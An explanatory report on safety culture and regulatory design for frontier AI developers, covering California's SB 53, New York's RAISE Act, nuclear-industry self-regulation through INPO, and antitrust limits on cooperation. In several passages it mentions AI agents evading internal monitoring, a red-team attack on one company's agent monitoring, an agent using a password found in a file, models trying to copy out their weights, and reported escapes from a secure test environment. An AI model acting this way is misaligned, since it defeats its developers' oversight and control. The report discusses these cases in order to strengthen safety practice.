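# Safety culture and regulatory design for frontier AI developers

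## Frontier AI developers, their safety duties and the terms of the debate

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies do this, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek in China. The worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems on its own, or escape its developer's control. Developers, legislators and researchers disagree about who should prevent this and how.

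"Most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

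*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The study concludes that California's criteria cover only xAI and OpenAI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, also names Google and Anthropic among the developers covered by California and EU rules. The longer list is probably safer to use, because outside estimates of training compute are weak evidence of whom a law covers, and SB 53 also applies to developers that have only started a large enough training run.

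### The life of a model, and where it can go wrong

During training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through a network and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so theft is a danger from the start. The model may also develop unexpected abilities. Some developers try to forecast abilities beforehand using scaling laws, which are regular patterns linking computing power to performance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI that recommends such forecasts before development begins.

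Testing overlaps with training. Staff and outside specialists probe the model for dangerous skills and add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Tests can miss skills that testers did not think to look for or lacked time to draw out. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, therefore recommends giving testers at least twenty business days of access before release. According to Kodama and Chen, it also provides for access to versions of the model with few guardrails, where security allows. Commercial pressure, however, gives developers a reason to spend less time on testing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* account, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing and that the testing went ahead without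 adequate security checks.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to write code. This often begins well before the public hears of the model. Outsiders see least at this stage, while the model may have access to the company's own systems. The particular hazard is that the model gets round the controls meant to monitor it. In early 2026 Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and he or she found several new vulnerabilities. This was a single exercise on part of one company's defences, and other developers' controls may differ.

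A developer can release a model gradually. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Mythos model. Reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own then pushed the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Once a model is out, people can misuse it in ways the testers never tried, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back. Monitoring, the last stage, therefore has no natural end. The developer watches for misuse and malfunction, and ideally tests the model again when circumstances change, such as when many more people gain access. At this stage, the developer can fail by not noticing an incident, or by noticing it and telling nobody.

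### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers write three kinds of document about these dangers.

A *safety framework* is a policy in which a developer states which dangers it tests for, which results it would consider alarming, and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a commitment made in advance. For example, a developer might commit to holding back any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen until certain safeguards are ready. The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight, and a "red line" can halt further development or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the earliest detailed policies, which were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many other developers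 have since published policies, with real differences between them. In a later edition of METR's report, Nvidia and Cohere stand out for stressing risks specific to a field of use, and xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

A *system card* is a report on a single model that the developer publishes at release, covering test results, known risks and safeguards. SB 53 requires much the same information in a "transparency report", but lets developers publish a system card instead.

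A *risk report* is broader in scope. In it, the developer argues how much danger its models pose as of a certain date, including models that only its own staff can use. Anthropic issued one in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on automated research and development. METR also reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The developer writes all three documents, chooses the tests and reports the results. SB 53 also lets developers black out passages in what they publish under it to protect trade secrets or security. A reader can check such a document for consistency, but can rarely tell from it what the developer failed to test.

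### What counts as catastrophic

US frontier laws do not deal with every harm that AI might do. They aim at catastrophic risk, and SB 53 defines this in two parts. One is size: the model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other is the route by which the harm comes about. The model must do one of the following:

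- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both the casualty figure and one of the three routes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a plain-language guide, lists the figure and the routes side by side, which could leave the impression that any one of them is enough. The statute also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

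The death threshold is a political choice. Earlier versions of US bills set it at 100 deaths, and several state legislatures then settled on 50. In the EU, a single death or a violation of fundamental rights can be a "serious incident" that the developer must report. The California definition is further limited to a "single incident", so a model that helped with ten thousand small frauds would probably never meet it, however large the total loss.

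### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A speed limit is a prescriptive rule because it sets a number that drivers must not exceed. Kitchen hygiene regulation in many countries is goal-based, which means the authority sets the aim and the business chooses how to meet it and defends that choice. The restaurant must serve safe food, and the owner has to work out where food could spoil in that particular kitchen and show an inspector how the staff prevent it.

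AI rules include both prescriptive and goal-based examples. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese standard of April 2025 for generative AI services as prescriptive because it covers 31 categories of risk and gives concrete criteria for evaluating a model before release. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to goal-based on security. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out, then chooses measures adequate to that goal. The list must at least include outsiders without state backing, and insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out. SB 53 falls between the two approaches. It requires a large developer to publish a framework and lists the topics, but the developer sets its own thresholds.

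Prescriptive rules are easy to enforce but go out of date quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar complaint in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Goal-based rules adapt better, but they need inspectors who can judge whether a developer's answer is good or only sounds plausible.

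### From licensing proposals to federal bills

- **2023:** OpenAI openly advocated government licensing of powerful frontier models, as CSIS recounts.
- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put mitigations in place.
- **December 2024:** Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them, pledged to assess their models for safety before making them public.
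- **September to December 2025:** California enacted SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly calls much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047, and New York followed with its RAISE Act.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signed an order, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.
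- **Summer 2026:** Illinois adopted a law with compulsory outside audits, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for uniform national rules that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits, which Trump called "morally binding" and which has no enforcement mechanism.
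- **December 2026:** Legislators put forward two stronger federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, alongside a revised FRONTIER Act.

Binding rules came earlier outside the United States. China has required security assessments of many public AI services since August 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

The American federal position is hard to pin down. The June order expressly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. Yet the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month, and by October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, similarly argue that the MONITOR Act, which would require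 developers to get approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Congress has been slow to act, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, noted in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills cleared by committee had reached the House floor. The three frontier bills now proposed would all preserve stronger state laws, so preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject, has lost ground for now.

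### Five views and five questions

There is more agreement about frontier AI safety than the politics suggest. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four duties in every one: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks and reducing them. CSIS describes these duties as a minimum common denominator. The debate is about what else safety requires, and five views dominate it.

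1. Safety depends first on the developer's own culture, because the people inside see danger earliest and no rulebook can cover everything they do when nobody is checking.
2. The law should require developers to disclose their risks and should protect employees who speak up, because neither governments nor the public can respond to a danger they do not know about.
3. Developers should have to prove that a system is safe before they use or release it, because whoever creates a danger should carry the burden of proof.
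4. Independent outsiders should examine developers and be able to stop them, because companies should not, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts it, "grade their own homework".
5. Existing law, liability and insurance are enough for now, because courts can already make companies pay for harm, and rules written this early would lock in bad guesses.

Many people hold more than one of these positions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants both "robust legal liability" and regulation. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. People often disagree mainly about which measures to put first or emphasize, based on which must work for the others to be useful.

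That depends on five questions that are at least partly factual. The first is whether lessons from nuclear power, aviation and oil carry over to AI. Those who stress culture or proof of safety rely on this, because they borrow many of their tools from such industries. The second is whether developers keep safety promises that nobody enforces. If they mostly do, the case for compulsion is weaker. The third is whether serious incidents would be reported and whether anyone would learn from them. Disclosure laws depend on this, and so does liability, since nobody can sue over a harm that stays secret. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made this third question urgent.

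It is unclear whether anyone can yet make a sound safety case for a frontier model, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. If no one can, a duty to prove safety becomes either a ban or a formality. It is also unclear whether outside reviewers can be both independent and well informed, because only the developer can grant the access they need unless they have a legal power to demand it. An early test is close. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. However, the auditors have no deadline to finish, and each company will choose its own.

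## The view that safety depends first on the developer's own culture

A company whose leaders and staff do not care about danger can evade almost any rule. It can pick a lenient auditor, or write the safety document that the law requires and then ignore it. *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, a summary of a preprint by the researcher David Manheim, cites carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. People who hold this view accept that audits, standards and risk analysis are useful, but mainly to a company that already wants to be safe, and think they become formalities elsewhere. The argument is fairly strong for AI, because much of the danger arises during training and internal deployment, when few people outside the company can see it.

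The oil company BP is an example of this problem. In 2009 BP said its goal was "no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment", and reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In those same years its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three potentially life-threatening accidents within a fortnight, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and its pipelines caused the worst spill ever recorded on Alaska's North Slope. Then in April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 men. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) concluded that BP had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing slips and sprains, and neglected process safety, the control of hazards like fires and explosions. So the injury figures could improve while the larger danger grew. In a survey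 of the rig owner's crew a few weeks before the blowout, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### From Chernobyl to just culture

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its review of the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before it had an agreed meaning, so INSAG wrote the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) to define it. INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

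INSAG mainly argued that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. An operator can tick every line of a checklist without noticing that the readings make no sense. Managers therefore have to provide a framework, and individuals have to apply it thoughtfully. The framework includes a policy that puts safety above production schedules, enough experienced staff to work without haste, and an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior management. INSAG expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

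The psychologist James Reason developed the version of this idea that has most influenced American aviation regulators. As the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) recounts, Reason argued in 1997 that a safe organisation needs an *informed culture*, in which the people in charge know what is going wrong. This requires staff to report errors and near misses, including their own (a reporting culture). They will only do so if the organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes (a just culture). Aviation's confidential reporting schemes rely on the same principle. The organisation then has to draw the right lessons from the reports (a learning culture) and change any procedure that contributes to errors (a flexible culture).

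Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent reads files it should not have had access to. Under a just culture, the engineer reports this without fear of punishment, and the company fixes the permission system so that no one can repeat the mistake. Someone who had switched off the monitoring to save time would still face discipline.

How far managers can create such a culture depends on what culture is. The organisational theorist Edgar Schein distinguished three levels: visible artifacts, the values an organisation professes, and the shared assumptions its members rarely state. Artifacts are the easiest to change and assumptions the hardest. Reason focused more on what an organisation has and does, which managers can alter, than on its underlying assumptions. In Schein's terms, a developer's published safety framework is a professed value. Readers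 may learn very little from it about what staff assume will happen if a test result could delay a launch.

### Habits that keep accidents rare, and how they decay

In the 1980s researchers began to study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the standard examples. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five habits. The AI examples below illustrate what each habit might mean in practice.

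| Habit | What people do | A counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | They treat small anomalies as signs of larger trouble | A team investigates one strange run in a thousand, although the model passed the test overall |
| Reluctance to simplify | They distrust the convenient explanation | Reviewers do not accept that a model was "confused" until they have checked whether it recognised the test |
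| Sensitivity to operations | Leaders know what is happening on the front line | Executives see a daily list of internal agents running without monitoring |
| Commitment to resilience | They prepare to contain errors that they failed to prevent | Staff rehearse cutting off an agent's credentials and undoing its changes |
| Deference to expertise | In trouble, whoever knows most decides, whatever their rank | The engineer on duty can halt a training run at 3 a.m. without waiting for a vice-president |

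Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that such organisations value maintenance as well as novelty, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame. They think AI companies mostly do the reverse, and describe safety reviewers without a veto, research on harms that must pass through the legal and public relations departments, and constant time pressure. Their account is plausible, but their documented cases come mainly from social media, driverless cars and healthcare algorithms, so they are weaker evidence about frontier developers than about technology companies in general.

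Good habits can also decay without anyone deciding to be reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. A few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in cold weather, but NASA went ahead under schedule and organisational pressure.

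Something similar could easily happen with AI monitoring. An alert goes off because an internal agent has used a password it found in a file. Staff investigate and find that the agent was doing its job. After the fiftieth such alert, the team raises the threshold so that the alerts stop. Nobody has decided that agents may use any password they find, but in practice they now can. Badly chosen safety measures may speed this up. If a checklist borrowed from aviation makes no sense in a research laboratory, staff will learn to skip it, and may learn to skip more useful steps too.

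### How the US nuclear industry polices itself

The most ambitious attempt to spread a safety culture through a whole industry followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's own safety body, later called the accident the industry's "first significant wake-up call" and blamed it on hardware, procedures, training and attitudes to safety. That October, the presidential commission on the accident recommended stricter government standards, but also told the industry to set and enforce standards of its own. The utilities founded INPO in December, largely out of self-interest, because an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others.

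The oil spill commission studied INPO closely as a possible model for oil drilling. At the time, around 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

1. Every two years, INPO sends about twenty people to inspect each site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit.
2. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more on review. Its members watch the staff handle exercises in a simulator. They do not write their report as a checklist, because INPO wants to discourage a box-ticking mentality.
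3. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. It tells only the utilities' chief executives and site managers. Any lesson useful to other plants goes on a private website without the name of the site.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
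5. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looks at the grades and charges the better sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its cover.

About 40% of sites earned a 1, and 10 to 15% earned a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO had about 400 staff and a $99 million budget, paid by the utilities. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often cannot afford to do.

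INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive problems, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. Its concerns led the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order a shutdown. A panel of industry peers condemned the company's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

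### What is known of INPO's effect

INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission in August 2010 how self-regulation had transformed the industry's safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission mostly agreed, noting that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly, and radiation accident rates by a factor of six since the 1980s. But this before-and-after comparison cannot isolate INPO's effect. Government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and all the utilities belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

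The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) points to clear failures at Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, where severe safety problems arose because managers ignored or retaliated against workers who raised concerns. Both cases came well over a decade after INPO's founding, so peer inspections did not guarantee that staff could speak freely. The Union has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

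The best statistical evidence concerns safety culture itself rather than INPO. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) uses a survey from summer 2010 with usable answers from 2,876 workers at 63 sites (97% of US plants). It averages the answers at each site and compares the result with measures of the plant's performance in the same year and the next. A negative correlation means plants with a better culture score had fewer problems.

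| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspectors' findings of poor problem-solving | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
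| Staff injury rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall culture score were statistically significant. The significant ones ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores accounted for roughly 7 to 21% of the variation between plants. These correlations are modest, but about the same size as those found in safety research in other industries. The injury rate was the only measure with no significant correlation in either year, which fits the BP case. A company that judges its culture by counting injuries may learn little about its risk of a major accident.

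Morrow and colleagues do not claim that culture caused the results. Workers may well rate their plant's culture lower just after several emergency shutdowns. The 2011 figures are somewhat stronger evidence because the survey came first, but a badly run plant is likely to stay badly run from one year to the next. Some of the measures are also inspectors' judgements about matters close to culture, which could inflate the link. INPO owns the survey data and employed one of the three researchers. Because all these plants were INPO members, the study cannot show whether INPO improved their culture.

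Culture is hard to measure. Workers in the same survey rated their own sense of responsibility for safety at an average of 6.54 out of 7. People evidently rate themselves favourably, and this turned out to be the least useful part of the questionnaire. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, found that a specialised safety-culture scale did not distinguish between groups within a plant that should have differed. The National Academies treat survey scores mainly as a way to start conversations between managers and staff. The difficulty of measuring culture may be part of why the NRC has not made it a legal duty. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complains that the NRC's 2011 policy statement praised a positive safety culture without requiring plant owners to have one.

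### What this would mean for an AI developer

Most of the proposals for AI take a practice from an older industry and put it inside the developer.

An internal audit team would report to the board, not to the executives whose work it examines. It would check, for instance, whether the company ran every test promised in its safety framework, and whether it ran them on the version of the model it released. It could also check whether monitoring covers as many internal agents as the company's risk report implies. The auditors would establish whether the company is doing what its leaders believe it is doing, but would not decide which risks are acceptable.

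Stop-work authority means that any employee can halt an activity that looks unsafe. Shell encourages workers on its rigs to use this authority and gives awards to those who do, calling them "Goal Zero Heroes". At an AI developer, an employee might halt a training run, an internal deployment or a launch. This would be expensive, and managers might resent anyone who raised a false alarm, which is presumably why Shell gives awards. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object achieves little by itself. The company has to agree beforehand that an objection will be decisive, or it will have to argue under deadline about whether to heed it each time someone objects.

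Near-miss reviews apply the principles of just culture to events that did no harm. When monitoring catches an agent trying to bypass a restriction, the company would investigate as though the attempt had succeeded and tell other teams what it learned.

This information also has to reach people at the top, such as a board committee on risk and an executive with no responsibility for sales or release dates. The US Navy has gone furthest in separating responsibility for safety from responsibility for cost and schedule. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. The managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule can now choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces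 the rules. According to the oil spill commission, the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Kroll and colleagues mention one later loss, the USS Scorpion, but it sank after the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. The equivalent at an AI company would be a head of product who can choose only among safeguards that a separate safety office has approved.

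The last proposal is an AI equivalent of INPO. The nearest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for the Forum from industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary initiatives can apply the companies' own expertise to emerging risks. Like INPO, the Forum is run by the industry and used to share good practice. But INPO's influence came from inspecting every plant and telling each chief executive's peers how that plant had done, with the backing of an insurer and a regulator. So far, the Forum has no known equivalent of the inspections, the grades or the link to insurance.

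A stronger Forum would also have to stay separate from lobbying. The oil spill commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute as the oil industry's safety body because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet.

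### The antitrust obstacle

American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing information with each other. Frontier developers compete directly for the same customers, and US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The oil spill commission foresaw the same difficulty for drilling companies, whose executives would want assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims.

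In September 2026 the risk became concrete for AI. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate to slow down and strengthen safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that on 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that a coordinated slowdown gives paying customers less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

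Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to rivals settling the matter privately. Their lead lawyer argues that this would also harm safety, by leaving it to self-serving deals between very powerful companies. A public essay and three public replies may not amount to an agreement, but a general counsel who has read the complaint will probably be more cautious about the next joint meeting on safety, whatever the court decides.

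The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Sharing near misses or inspecting one another's monitoring does not limit what anybody sells, and American courts generally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. Courts treat agreements to restrict output far more harshly, and a joint promise to build weaker models or release them later looks more like that. An INPO for AI would therefore be legally safe in most of its work, but at risk when it told a member to hold back a model. AI developers might avoid this risk by dividing the work as at Peach Bottom, where the industry's inspectors made the criticisms and the NRC ordered the shutdown, but a government agency would need a comparable power. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

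### Normal accidents, and whether a company can choose its culture

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any culture could prevent the worst accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone is diligent. Complexity here means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help much, because they add more parts that can interact. Such a system is also hard to organise, because unforeseen problems require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires staff drilled to follow strict central procedures.

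AI development only partly fits this description. Training is complex but loosely coupled, since a developer can pause it for a week and lose mainly money. Large numbers of AI agents with access to a company's systems come closer to what Perrow feared, because they act faster than people can read and take one another's mistakes as instructions.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations manage both kinds of control. An aircraft carrier's crew follows strict hierarchy in routine work but defers to whoever knows best in an emergency. This is a good answer to the claim about organisation, but Perrow's theory concerns rare accidents, so a long run without one cannot refute it. A better reply may be that culture affects design as well as operation. A developer that takes Perrow seriously can loosen the coupling by slowing its agents down or making them wait for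 approval at certain steps. But Perrow recommended giving up the most dangerous technologies, among which he counted nuclear power, and a company's internal culture seems unlikely to lead it to that conclusion about its main product.

Kroll and colleagues object that managers cannot install a culture, because it grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and determines which actions seem legitimate there. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because everyone could see that the dissent was a formality. The engineers who warned about Challenger were sincere and expert, but still could not stop the launch. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes a list of practices, including most of those above. Reason's work implies that managers should change what they can control, such as who reports to whom and what happens to a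 person who raises the alarm, and expect assumptions to follow slowly. Kroll and colleagues may be close to this view, because they too want protected channels for critics and real power over decisions. In practice, a developer's culture should be judged by what happened the last time somebody objected to a launch.

Another difficulty is that industries tend to acquire a safety culture only after a disaster. INPO came after Three Mile Island, SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher, Exxon's safety management system after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after the leak at Bhopal. The summary of Manheim's preprint gives a reason why AI may be especially slow to change. People pay attention to risks they meet constantly or whose consequences they suffer themselves, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. AI companies have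 also inherited their norms from universities, where few people think of research as dangerous, and from start-ups that prize speed. Waiting for a disaster is a poor way to acquire a safety culture if an AI disaster could be much larger than an oil spill.

This pattern has exceptions, though. BP had several disasters and learned little from them. Less catastrophic events can also prompt change. The meltdown at Three Mile Island stayed contained, yet the nuclear industry set up INPO within nine months. Aviation improved without any single turning point. In the 1950s airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year and only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, which gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to make flying safer. A serious scare might therefore be enough for AI. In late September 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the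 company was pausing training for a second time. Pausing after an escape is consistent with the theory of high-reliability organisations, but having to do it twice suggests that the company had not fully fixed the problem the first time.

The strongest evidence against putting culture before regulation probably comes from offshore oil and gas. From 2004 to 2009, the industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to differences in both culture and regulation. But if the same company behaves differently in the two regions, its regulators are likely part of the reason. The commission concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, and that oversight would not be enough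 unless the industry also changed its culture.

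## The view that the law should require disclosure and protect those who speak up

To set a safety standard for frontier AI today, a legislature would have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much, which tests would reveal it, and which safeguards are good enough. Developers' own policies differ on these questions, and nobody can yet show which answers are right. People who favour disclosure conclude that the law should begin more modestly, by making developers state publicly what they do about catastrophic risk, holding them to it, and protecting any employee who reports that they are not doing it. The public and later lawmakers can then use the resulting evidence to work out what the standard should be.

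*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, says lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Requiring disclosure lets them act now without committing to a technical standard. Developers design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

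A disclosure law may also help developers that are already fairly open, because it stops less careful rivals from saving money by publishing less. When California passed SB 53, its legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported enough. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

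### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that rewrote it largely on California's model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The final fines are a tenth of those amounts.

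Both laws put most of their duties on large developers (those above $500 million in revenue), which must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics:

1. how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies as a result;
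4. how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of outside assessors;
6. when it will update the framework;
7. how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes all this happen;
10. the risks of internal deployment, including a model getting round oversight.

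The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer still chooses the content. For instance, it has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could presumably write that it seldom uses them.

When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. The report can appear on the same day as the model, and neither law gives anyone time to read it before release.

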